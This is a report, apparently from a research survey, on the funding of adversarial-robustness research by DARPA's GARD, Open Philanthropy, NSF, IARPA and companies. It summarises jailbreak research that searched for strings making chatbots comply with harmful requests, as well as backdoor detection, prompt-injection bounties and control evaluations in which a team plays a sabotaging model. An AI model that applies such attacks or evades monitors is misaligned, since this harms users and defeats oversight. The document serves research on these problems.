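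Armory, the testbed, is for people who check whether a system is safe to use, including systems bought from other companies. An evaluator chooses a scenario, which sets the task, the data and the attacker's abilities, then connects a model and its defence. Armory runs the attack and measures how well the model performs. Most of the attacks come from ART, and MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios. Evaluators can change the scenario slightly and repeat the test to see whether the defence still works.

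In company slides, Two Six Technologies (2023) said Armory covered evasion and poisoning attacks. Armory's tests applied to image classification, object detection, multi-object tracking, speech recognition and speaker identification. This range went well beyond the image classification that dominated the research literature when GARD began, and it included the sound and video tasks DARPA had asked for.

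Thorough tests of poisoning defences take much more computation than tests of evasion defences. For evasion, the evaluator can train one model and then alter its inputs. For poisoning, the evaluator has to corrupt the training data and train a new model on it, and has to repeat this for each amount of corrupted data they want to test. If the attack plants a backdoor, they also have to test each model with and without the trigger.

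Because ART and Armory are closely connected, an evaluator using Armory may test a defence with the same ART attacks that its developer used while designing it. If the developer adjusted the defence until it survived those attacks, a good result is little evidence that it would survive others. Armory can make tests easier to repeat, but someone still has to tailor an attack to each defence, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2020.

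DARPA intended the Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText (APRICOT) dataset for research on patches that fool object detectors in the physical world. A patch is a printed pattern that an attacker can stick on an object or place near it. Unlike a bounded perturbation, a patch may change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It has to keep working as the light, distance and camera angle change. Laboratories cannot easily recreate each other's physical conditions, so a shared dataset makes their results easier to compare.

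A fixed set of patches has the same weakness as a fixed library of attacks, because nobody could tailor the patches to later defences. DARPA says APRICOT's users can also project things in 3D to replicate physical attacks. If this lets them insert their own patches, they can test a defence against a patch designed to beat it.

The training materials from Google Research include tutorials and the deliberately broken defences, which DARPA called "test dummies". Each dummy represents a common approach to defence. Someone who tests one and concludes that it is robust has made a mistake and can go back to find it. There is no such check with a real defence, because a failed attack may mean either that the defence works or that the attacker did a poor job. Carlini, Athalye and others had repeatedly found that designers took the failure of a poor attack as evidence that their defence worked. The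 materials therefore addressed a real weakness in researchers' skills rather than in the defences themselves.

DARPA (2019) announced GARD in February 2019, and the universities in Chicago and Maryland had been working on it for two years when the tools came out. Publicity for the tools nevertheless led some writers to misdate the programme. ClearanceJobs puts its announcement in January 2022. That month, *DARPA Releases GARD Program to Help Strengthen AI Against Attacks* (Hunter, 2022) called it a new programme on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, a group that promotes computing research. The correct date matters for judging GARD's influence, because a programme that began in December 2019 could have funded papers published in 2020 and 2021.

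### Scores and targets

Armory could provide the accuracy scores needed to calculate DARPA's two metrics. Scoring object detectors also requires deciding what counts as a correct answer, since a detector can find an object but mislabel it or draw the box in the wrong place.

DARPA's 2021 announcement, the programme's web page (DARPA's *GARD*) and the 2022 summary from the weapons-testing office include no such scores. They show that the programme produced tools for measuring defences. Nobody can check from them whether GARD succeeded by its own standard, because they don't show whether any defence met the final target of recovering more than 95% of the lost accuracy, or even the first target of 30%.

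Secrecy is an unlikely explanation, because Draper described all of GARD's research as open source and public. The teams' papers could include scores even if DARPA left them out of its summaries. Those papers could be traced through the award numbers in HigherGov's records, since researchers often cite such numbers in their acknowledgements. A team's own scores would be weaker evidence than the government evaluator's, because the team would usually have chosen the attacks. Comparing them with DARPA's targets would also require the undefended model's accuracy on the same test.

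In spring 2024, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and against noise patterns added to a system's inputs. DefenseScoop's account of his remarks contains no figures for any defence and nothing about poisoning.

Turek's claim could be true even if every defence missed the later targets, because a defence is state of the art when no other does better. For example, the defence by Mądry and colleagues was the strongest that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018, but its CIFAR-10 results fell well short of GARD's phase 2 target.

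DARPA's representatives also described different ambitions for the programme. In an interview with Federal News Network, one speaker said GARD aimed for a theory that would protect against attacks nobody had thought of yet. Draper said on the podcast that he did not think any single defence could be "perfect forever", because cyber defence had never produced one. The two views are compatible if the theory was a long-term goal and the tools were a way to manage in the meantime. But Draper's plan for a continual supply of new defences assumes that attackers will keep breaking the old ones, and DARPA had complained about that cycle in its call for bids.

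### The transfer to the Pentagon

Turek also announced in 2024 that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the Defense Department had formed in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. DARPA usually works on early research and needs another organisation to turn the results into something the armed forces can use. Turek thought the office was a natural choice because it could share the tools across the department. The transfer followed DARPA's budget plans, which called for passing GARD's work to other parts of the department in fiscal 2024.

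The transfer is evidence that GARD delivered its tools, but weaker evidence that the military used them. Turek said only that it "might enable" the tools to spread throughout the department and that the military could adapt them to its needs. In the remarks DefenseScoop reported, he named no military system that used a GARD defence. Adapting the tools could take considerable work, because GARD had excluded military systems and data from its research. A defence that protects a detector on public photographs may perform differently on images from a military sensor.

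In March 2025, DARPA told prospective bidders for SABER, its later programme on attacking battlefield AI, that military red teams lacked adequate tools for testing AI under operational conditions. DARPA had reason to stress the gap, since it was presenting a programme to fill it. SABER's task also differed from GARD's, because a red team needs ways to attack a complete system in the field. But Draper had intended Armory for anyone who tests AI systems, and a year after the transfer DARPA considered the available tools inadequate for military red teams.

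## Grants from foundations and other public agencies

While DARPA was funding GARD, Open Philanthropy, a private US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was supporting research on adversarial robustness for a different reason. It had worked on the risks of advanced AI since 2015, and it hoped that work on making models harder to fool would also help keep far more capable ones safe. From January 2021 it made a series of grants to university researchers, most lasting three years.

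### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for many of them, and both publish short descriptions of them. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Robin Jia's award to August 2021, and its *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* dates Cihang Xie's two awards to January 2021 and January 2023. Open Philanthropy (2021) announced support for robustness research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Tübingen in its newsletter for April to June 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), a third-party copy of the funder's records, dates both Stanford grants to August 2021. The date of Matthias Bethge's grant also comes from a third-party copy. The descriptions of the grants marked "probably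 2021" have almost the same wording as those of the dated grants, and most list the same grant investigator, Catherine Olsson.

| Researcher | University | Amount | Date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | January 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Announced April–June 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | $590,000 | Probably 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
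| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | $300,000 | Probably 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Probably 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Probably 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Probably 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | $730,000 | Probably 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
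| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | August 2021 | Longterm Wiki |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | January 2023 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Bethge | Tübingen | $575,000 | February 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | After August 2021 | Open Philanthropy |

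The fifteen grants went to thirteen researchers and totaled about $6.4 million. The first twelve accounted for $5.4 million, or roughly $1.8 million a year over three years. That annual amount is about a tenth of what DARPA requested for GARD in fiscal 2020.

A typical grant was about $330,000 over three years, or $110,000 a year. Xie's second grant, of $114,000, was for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. If it covered about a year, a typical grant could support two students for all three years. That is enough to determine a doctoral student's thesis topic, and it probably mattered most to researchers at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy described six of the first twelve grants as support for early-career research, and a seventh paid for Raghunathan's postdoctoral work.

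However, several of the recipients were already prominent in the subject. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras wrote the 2017 paper on adversarial training with two others, and their grants made up 46% of the money in the first twelve grants. Wagner had helped to break the ten detectors in 2017 and most of the nine defences in 2018. These researchers had helped to create the field, so Open Philanthropy did not draw them into it, though it may have kept some of them there for longer.

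### Gaps in the grant records

A search for grants with "robustness" in the title misses some of the money. Open Philanthropy gave UC Berkeley $1,111,000 over three years for Jacob Steinhardt's students to work on "robustness, value learning, aggregating preferences, and other areas of machine learning". Counting all of it would raise the $6.4 million total by 17%, but the description doesn't specify how much was for robustness. The search can also overcount, since Jia's grant also covers out-of-distribution generalisation, which is how well a model performs on inputs unlike its training data when nobody is attacking it.

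Public grant records leave out some payments. Open Philanthropy does not usually publish contractor agreements, but it made an exception for the $2,351 it reimbursed Steinhardt and three colleagues for computing costs in a study of attacks that a defence's designers had not foreseen. Grants for an organisation's general costs are a bigger problem, since they can fund a robustness project without naming it. Funders also revise their records, as Open Philanthropy did in July 2023 when it changed the amount of Raghunathan's first grant.

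Charting multi-year grants by award date distorts the timing of spending. All of Mądry's $1.43 million falls in 2021, although the grant was meant to last three years. A chart of the grants in the table would show a burst in 2021 and little or nothing in 2022, when most of the recipients were in the middle of their work. Spreading each sum over the life of the grant would allow a better comparison with the number of papers published each year.

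### Whether the work helped AI safety

Open Philanthropy described all of the first twelve grants as supporting research "as a means to improve AI safety" but did not explain in the descriptions how the research would do this. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) explains more fully that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety rules, and that researchers could measure and reduce this failure by studying how models behave at their worst. Random tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure, and people who attack image classifiers had been searching for such failures for years.

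The argument is weakest where it moves from image classifiers to other systems. A bounded perturbation makes a classifier mislabel an image. Open Philanthropy was worried about capable AI systems pursuing goals that nobody had given them, and a defence against bounded perturbations might do nothing to prevent that. The grantees' later publications are a partial test of whether work on classifiers carries over to other systems.

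Brendel's group stayed close to the original subject. Their paper *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposed a check on whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. They slightly modify the defended network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak. The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check, while stronger attacks that break those defences passed it. Google's broken defences for GARD served a similar purpose as practice material, but Brendel's method plants a known fault in the model being tested. An attack that passes could still miss weaknesses in the unmodified network. The method plausibly benefits AI safety, because people testing any kind of model can conclude that a defence works when their attack was too weak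 to break it.

Kolter's work offers the best support for the funder's reasoning. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), he, Andy Zou and colleagues looked for strings of characters that would make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, as a pixel can, so they used the calculation behind attacks on images only to shortlist replacements for each piece of the string, then tested many of them and kept the best. Strings found on openly available models also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the researchers could not see, much as some adversarial images from 2013 fooled networks they were not designed for. Kolter later helped develop a defence for language models that Open Philanthropy (2025) listed as a promising alternative to adversarial training.

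Other grantees moved further from adversarial robustness. In 2023, Mądry's group published a way to protect photographs from AI editing by adding perturbations too small to see. This used an attack technique for protection. He also went to OpenAI that year to lead a team on catastrophic risks. Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of the US public, also in 2023. In June 2025, Good Ventures awarded Song $3.39 million over three years to measure how well language models can carry out cyberattacks, according to its *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*. The award was ten times her robustness grant.

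These careers suggest that the grants supported people who went on to do safety research, but they are weak evidence that the grants caused it. Kolter's attack on chatbots came out when much of machine learning was turning to language models, and researchers without such grants made the same move. Berger and Oehlsen also recall, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, that Open Philanthropy aimed in its early years to give grantees "substantial flexibility". A professor with one of these grants could change direction as the field did, whereas a performer in GARD had to work toward DARPA's objectives and be evaluated by its tests.

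### Redwood Research's experiment

Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, tested the link between robustness and safety more directly. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied adversarial training to a system that used a language model to continue short passages of fiction. The system was never to produce a continuation in which somebody got hurt. This artificial rule was a reasonable stand-in for the rules that people might want a powerful system to follow, because it was easy to understand but hard to define exactly.

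The researchers left the story-writing model unchanged and trained a separate classifier to estimate how likely a continuation was to describe an injury. The system discarded any continuation that scored above a threshold, which they could set very strictly without much harm to the quality of the stories. On ordinary prompts, the filter reduced the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the smallest rate they could measure. At that rate, a system that wrote a million continuations a day would still produce about 30 with injuries.

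The researchers used adversarial training to address the remaining failures. Contractors tried to write passages containing an injury that the classifier would miss, and the researchers trained the classifier on the successful ones. Some contractors used a tool that showed which words most affected the score and suggested replacements. Text has no natural counterpart to a limit on pixel changes, so the researchers measured robustness by how long an attacker took to find a successful attack. After adversarial training, the average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Performance on ordinary prompts did not get worse.

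Doubling an attacker's effort is a real improvement, but an attacker with half an hour would still usually succeed. The classifier had also trained on the same kinds of attacks, so the result is little evidence of how well it would resist new kinds.

Later in 2022, Ziegler gave a harsher assessment in *Takeaways from Our Robust Injury Classifier Project*. The team had hoped to build a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as anyone could tell, but fell well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and some were blatant. He thought poor choices in training might explain the result, so he did not consider it proof that the method cannot work.

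One of Ziegler's suggestions for future projects was to choose a task in which catastrophes require competence. Redwood's classifier could fail by misunderstanding a sentence, for example when a writer implied an injury without naming it. With advanced AI, the fear is that a system will understand the situation well and act harmfully anyway. Training that cannot remove every misunderstanding might still remove deliberate harm, but the two could not be distinguished in Redwood's task. Open Philanthropy adopted the suggestion in its 2025 call for proposals and recommended Ziegler's argument to applicants.

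### Other US government programmes

The National Science Foundation (NSF) was funding robustness research before either GARD or the 2021 grants. CPS-VO's *SaTC*, an entry in an archive of federally funded research, records an NSF award to MIT for adversarially robust machine learning that ran from August 2018 to July 2021. The award ended within months of the announcement of Open Philanthropy's grant to MIT. When grants from different funders follow each other this closely, work that took several years can't be credited to one funder alone.

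In 2018, NSF made a much larger award of nearly $10 million over five years for a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning led by Pennsylvania State University. This was more than all fifteen Open Philanthropy grants together. The Center's researchers studied attacks on trained models and on training data, and looked for defences with rigorous guarantees. The award came from NSF's cybersecurity programme, whose reviewers were used to thinking about attackers.

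In 2023, NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme for systems that remain safe in unexpected conditions. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures helped pay for it. This gave a foundation's priority the backing of NSF's peer review, but the same money can appear in funding records twice, as a philanthropic grant and as part of a public programme. The programme covered more than adversarial attacks, so only part of its budget counts as robustness funding.

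The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started two narrower programmes in 2019. In TrojAI, participants received trained models and had to build software that could detect which ones had backdoors without knowing the trigger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology scored the entries on models that participants had not seen. The first round used image classifiers for artificial traffic signs, and later rounds added language tasks. Unlike GARD's evaluators, the organisers knew the right answer for every model, because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

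The other programme, Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems (SAILS), dealt with attacks on the privacy of training data, which GARD had excluded. For example, an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data. IARPA does not publish its programme budgets, so any estimate of what the US government spent on these problems is incomplete.

DARPA followed GARD with SABER, a programme for attacking battlefield AI, which it opened to bidders on 12 March 2025. SABER is meant to find out how a particular military system fails, whereas GARD had looked for defences that would work across many models. DARPA wanted a team to assess autonomous ground and air vehicles close to deployment, combining adversarial attacks on their AI with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and physical interference. An attacker in the field might find it easier to jam a vehicle's sensors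 than to compute an adversarial example, and GARD's tests were not designed to compare such options. SABER's results could show which weaknesses matter most, but they will probably be harder to publish than GARD's, and vulnerabilities in one vehicle's software may reveal little about other models.

### What funders have asked for since 2025

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. That is more than six times the total of the fifteen robustness grants, but it covered 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy grouped five of them under adversarial machine learning, which it defined as exposing the weaknesses of large language models or systems that contain them. It did not mention images in that definition or in its summaries of the five areas. It marked four of the five as favourites, so interest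 in adversarial research had not fallen, but the systems under attack were now built on language models.

The failures of interest had also changed. For work on jailbreaks, Open Philanthropy wanted inputs that make a model competently pursue a forbidden goal, and it excluded cases in which a model misunderstands or makes a mistake. A stop sign misread as a speed limit sign would not have qualified. Open Philanthropy expected such mistakes to become rarer as developers made models more capable. Research on images gives some reason to doubt this, because classifiers that did very well on ordinary pictures still failed on adversarial ones. A language model that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs could likewise remain vulnerable to someone trying to cause them.

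Open Philanthropy also cared more about harmful behaviour that arises by accident than about behaviour that an attacker provokes, and described this as a preference for safety over security. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, usually assumes an attacker. Berger and Oehlsen use the term in something closer to this sense when they describe the organisation's approach, listing adversarial robustness among the ways to stop users from accessing a model's dangerous capabilities. A grant for "robustness" could therefore fund protection against malicious users or the study of models that behave harmfully without being attacked.

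Adversarial training had lost its place as the leading defence. Open Philanthropy wrote that on language models it "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities", and asked for alternatives. One of them, latent adversarial training, keeps the structure of the 2017 method by Mądry and colleagues but moves the attack inside the model. A network turns each input x into internal numbers called activations, written h(x) below. Training then solves a problem of this form:

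$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, h(x)+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the same as before, except that y is now the desired response and δ changes the activations instead of the input. This avoids the need to find a prompt that triggers the bad behaviour, which may be impossible when there are so many possible prompts.

The limit ε is hard to set. If it is small, the search misses prompts whose activations lie far from those seen in training, and Open Philanthropy thought such prompts might cause rare and extreme misbehaviour. A large limit lets the search find activations that no real prompt would produce, so training spends effort on attacks that cannot happen. One proposed remedy is to allow bigger changes in the directions where activations normally vary most.

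Open Philanthropy gave $45,000 for a project on latent adversarial training led by Stephen Casper. The University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety* reports a larger grant from the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, for adversarial training in the internal representations of language models, starting in March 2026. Open Philanthropy also gave $170,000 for Xiangyu Zhang's work at Purdue University on protecting language models from adversarial attacks.

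Open Philanthropy asked backdoor researchers to assume an attacker with full control over the model's internal parameters. It was most interested in methods that detect a triggering input while the model is running. It gave lower priority to distinguishing models with backdoors from clean ones, which had been TrojAI's central task, because it considered this too difficult. IARPA wanted backdoor research because it worried that somebody might tamper with a model. Open Philanthropy shared that concern, but it also saw a planted backdoor as a way to test whether safety methods could catch a model that had developed bad behaviour on its own.

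For alternatives to adversarial training, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call required methods that improve the model itself. It excluded filters and monitors placed around the model, reasoning that an attacker or the model might learn to evade them. This rule, which would have excluded Redwood's injury filter, resembles DARPA's 2019 rule for GARD, which excluded methods that only detect attacks. Open Philanthropy did fund monitoring under a different heading, control evaluations, in which one team plays a model trying to sabotage its developers and another team tries to get useful work out of the model safely.

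Public funders have also moved towards language models. Adversarial robustness is one of several themes in the University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*, where it means protecting language models from prompt injections and jailbreaks. Maryland's GARD team had earlier studied evasion and poisoning more generally. An NSF award covers defences against jailbreaks, the robustness of AI agents and ways to adapt large models to new tasks without losing robustness.

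The UK AI Security Institute runs a broader fund, the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with over £15 million. The fund has since grown to £27 million, and the institute has announced the first 60 grants. The institute describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control, without mentioning robustness or images. Some of the 60 projects may still involve adversarial attacks, so the fund's total doesn't show how much Britain spends on researching them.

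The term "adversarial robustness" has reappeared in a joint US programme. Griffin (2026), in *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*, a blog post from a company that serves grant applicants, reports that the two agencies announced a university research forum on 1 June 2026. Its three themes, all for national security, are adversarial robustness, interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and AI control. Griffin puts the planned projects at $750,000 to $3 million each. The agencies were then asking universities for information, so the announcement is evidence of their priorities but not yet of spending.

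Some of the remaining public money supports research that is not tied to one kind of input. NSF's *Statistical Understanding of Adversarial Training in Neural Networks* records a $180,000 award to Yue Xing at Michigan State University for August 2025 to July 2028. She is studying the theory of adversarial training and ways to adapt large pre-trained models robustly. The theory could apply to image classifiers, but the award does not require building a better one.

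## What companies paid for and what their security staff said they needed

Companies publish much less about their spending on adversarial robustness than DARPA or Open Philanthropy did. Much of the money goes on their own researchers' salaries and computing time, and companies rarely break down their research budgets by subject, so outsiders can't work out a total. They can see which tools and contests companies paid for, and which flaws companies now offer rewards for finding. Researchers have also asked the people who build and protect AI systems which attacks worry them, and their answers give some idea of whether the spending matched the need.

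### Support for research on image classifiers

Google Brain, one of Google's research groups, did some of the best-known early company research on adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), the organisers' plan for a research contest, credits one of them, the Google Brain engineer Alexey Kurakin, with showing that adversarial examples can exist in the physical world and with the first adversarial training at the scale of ImageNet. Training at that scale was difficult, and a company with its own data centres was better placed to attempt it than most university groups.

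Another organiser, Nicolas Papernot, was a doctoral student and an intern at Google Brain. He helped develop and maintain CleverHans, an open-source library for testing models against attacks. IBM had its own library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which GARD later paid to extend. A company can produce a library like this with little more than a few people's time, but it probably influences which attacks other researchers run, because they tend to use whatever is easiest to install.

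Companies also gave money to universities. Intel and Qualcomm funded Carlini and Wagner, who did not say in 2017 how much they had received. Intel later received funding itself as the leader of a GARD team.

A company can influence other people's research by running a contest, for which it supplies the prizes and the organisers' time. Google Brain ran one in 2017 at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that its purpose was to speed up research on adversarial examples. Teams submitted attacks, defences or both, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 photographs that the teams had not seen. The entries included 91 attacks designed to cause any wrong answer and 65 designed to cause a particular one.

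*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes the defence that came first among 107 teams in the contest. Its developers trained networks to clean up pictures altered by 14 kinds of attack, put one in front of each of four classifiers, and averaged the classifiers' outputs. The defence's accuracy averaged 95.3%, but *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that it fell as low as 11.8% under some attacks. The organisers ranked defences by average accuracy, whereas a real attacker would pick whichever attack worked best. Attackers also had to submit their programs without first trying them on the defences, so the contest did not test adaptive attacks.

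Google Brain's next contest dealt with both problems. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) asked defenders for a model that could tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture that was plainly one or the other, however much it differed from an existing photograph. The model could decline to answer when it was unsure, but a single confident mistake counted as a defeat. The first team to break a defence would win a small prize, and the team whose defence was first to survive for 90 days would win a large one. Five months later, DARPA told GARD's teams not to develop new attacks, the kind of work this contest rewarded.

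Other funders later supported some of the people involved in the contests. Cihang Xie, then at Johns Hopkins University, was on one of the top teams in 2017 and received the earliest of Open Philanthropy's robustness grants, in January 2021. Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen helped to organise the 2018 challenge with Kurakin and Papernot, and received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2023. Bethge was already an established professor, so he did not owe his career to Google. But a foundation looking for people to fund in 2021 would have found a field that company contests had helped to organise and that worked mostly on images.

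### The move to deployed language models

Since 2022, companies have directed most of their visible support at the language models they sell. Their bug bounties show the change most clearly. These are standing offers to pay outsiders who report security flaws, with published rules on which flaws qualify.

For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods collected the rules on reporting flaws from 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 40% paid for reports and 36% had no public channel for receiving them. Forty-eight companies, or 18%, mentioned flaws specific to AI. Tripadvisor was the first, in December 2018, and it did so to exclude its AI product. Three companies changed their rules on AI in 2021 and 2022 combined, seven in 2023, and at least twenty in 2024.

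The table gives the number of times companies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |

Adversarial examples account for five of the 140 entries that Piao and colleagues extracted. Even those five may not concern images, because companies define the term broadly. Microsoft, for example, describes adversarial perturbations as inputs that reliably produce a "highly unexpected output", which could also apply to text.

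Most companies that mention jailbreaks refuse to pay for them under their ordinary rules. Google's reasons were that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete prevention may be impossible. OpenAI excluded some problems because it could not fix them directly. But Google has a separate channel for reports of abuse, and Piao and colleagues quote one programme devoted to universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many subjects at once.

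Rewards for AI flaws are similar to those for other flaws. Of 33 programmes with public reward information, 20 used the same scale for both, nine paid more for AI flaws and four paid less. No company offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaw. A bounty is evidence of which flaws a company wants reported, but weak evidence of what the company spends, because the company pays nothing until somebody finds a flaw.

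Companies also protect language models with classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) gives two examples: Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields, which looks for prompt injections as they arrive, and Llama Guard 3, which checks requests and responses for unsafe content. Microsoft's security staff recommend several layers of protection, including keeping untrusted material separate and using fixed rules to stop data from leaving the system.

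GARD and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for alternatives to adversarial training both ruled out relying on such filters. But a company already selling a product can add a filter without retraining the model, and can replace the filter when attackers get past it. It may also accept a defence that stops most attackers, although *The Attacker Moves Second* found in 2025 that determined attackers could defeat most of the defences it tested.

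Red-teaming has also become a common part of developing language models. Facebook was the first company to set up an AI red team, and had done so by early 2020. The amount of red-teaming is hard to measure because companies keep much of it confidential. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) used interviews with 22 practitioners, partly because outsiders can seldom watch the work. *Organization Matters* (2025) drew on 17 interviews with red-teamers in companies and universities. Neither sample could show how many red-teamers companies employ or what they pay them.

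AI developers have also begun to fund outside researchers. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on the safety of AI systems more capable than people, with adversarial robustness among the eligible subjects. *Last Week in AI Security* (2026), a news digest, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored a contest in early 2026, with $40,000 in prizes, in which entrants attacked models with prompt injections. The six sponsors together offered about an eighth of a typical Open Philanthropy robustness grant, so the prizes are better evidence of what interested the companies than of how much they were willing to spend.

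Companies have spent much larger sums on buying start-ups. Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence, which tested AI models for weaknesses, but did not disclose the price. In September 2025 F5, a network and application security company, announced that it would pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, which sells protection for deployed language models. That is about 28 times the total of Open Philanthropy's fifteen robustness grants. The price of a start-up, however, goes to its owners and reflects what the buyer expects to earn from the product, and it need not fund any new research. Cisco (2026) has since published a report on AI security that covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and weaknesses in the supply chain for models and software.

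### What practitioners feared and what they had seen

In early 2020, just after GARD's teams had started work, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reported on interviews at 28 organisations. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, spoke to the people at each organisation who built machine-learning models and the people responsible for security. Ten of the organisations were in cybersecurity, and most of the rest were in other fields where security matters, such as healthcare and government.

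Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning and six chose theft of a model. Only two chose adversarial examples, and none chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as DARPA's altered stop sign. (The published answers add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one, so the counts contain a small error.) One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with malware and targeted phishing emails. Kumar and colleagues suggested that the physical attacks ranked low because the organisations did not make things like cars or drones. They also thought that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages, had drawn people's attention to poisoning.

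That study recorded what people feared. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also asked 139 practitioners, in an anonymous survey, whether anyone had got round one of their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but when asked for details, only five described an attack on machine learning. The others described data breaches or ordinary security problems, such as hackers using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, or gave too little detail to classify.

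Two of the five cases were poisoning. In one, a partner company's staff who feared that automation would replace them sabotaged the data they were supposed to label. Of the three evasion cases, one involved job applicants who sent large numbers of applications to learn what worked, and two involved self-driving vehicles that misread images. The people who reported the vehicle errors doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Nobody in the survey clearly described an attacker using a bounded perturbation on an image.

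Before naming any attacks, Grosse and colleagues asked the practitioners about their most pressing security challenges. Thirty-five answers concerned conventional security, seven mentioned poisoning, and three mentioned evasion. The practitioners then read a short description of each attack and explained why it did or did not matter to them. Those who dismissed evasion most often said that attackers could not reach the model's inputs (11 answers) or that the attack made no sense for their product (10). One who worked with podcasts said an attacker would have to corrupt copies held by several distributors. Seven doubted that anyone would bother. But five of the answers referred to training data, which evasion does not involve, so some people had misunderstood the question.

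How Grosse and colleagues recruited participants probably affected the results. They sent direct messages to members of online groups, including one for users of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and did not pay participants. About 29% of the participants said they knew something about adversarial machine learning, which is likely a higher share than among practitioners in general. Such a group should be better than most at recognising attacks, yet they reported very few. But one person declined to take part because of confidentiality, and others with a serious incident to report may have ignored the message for the same reason.

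Practitioners may also fail to notice attacks, so it helps to know how many systems an attacker could reach. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Only 4.1% worked on a system where an outsider could both submit inputs and obtain the model itself, as a white-box attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% for attacks that don't require obtaining the model. These figures are probably somewhat low, because many participants skipped some questions about access. The white-box figure also understates the danger in one respect, because about 48% of participants adapted models made by others, and an attacker might prepare adversarial examples on the original model and use them on the adapted one.

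Recent academic evidence is thin. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. They reported that people with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The two results for security had p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, but they came from six comparisons. The usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.008, so neither result is reliable.

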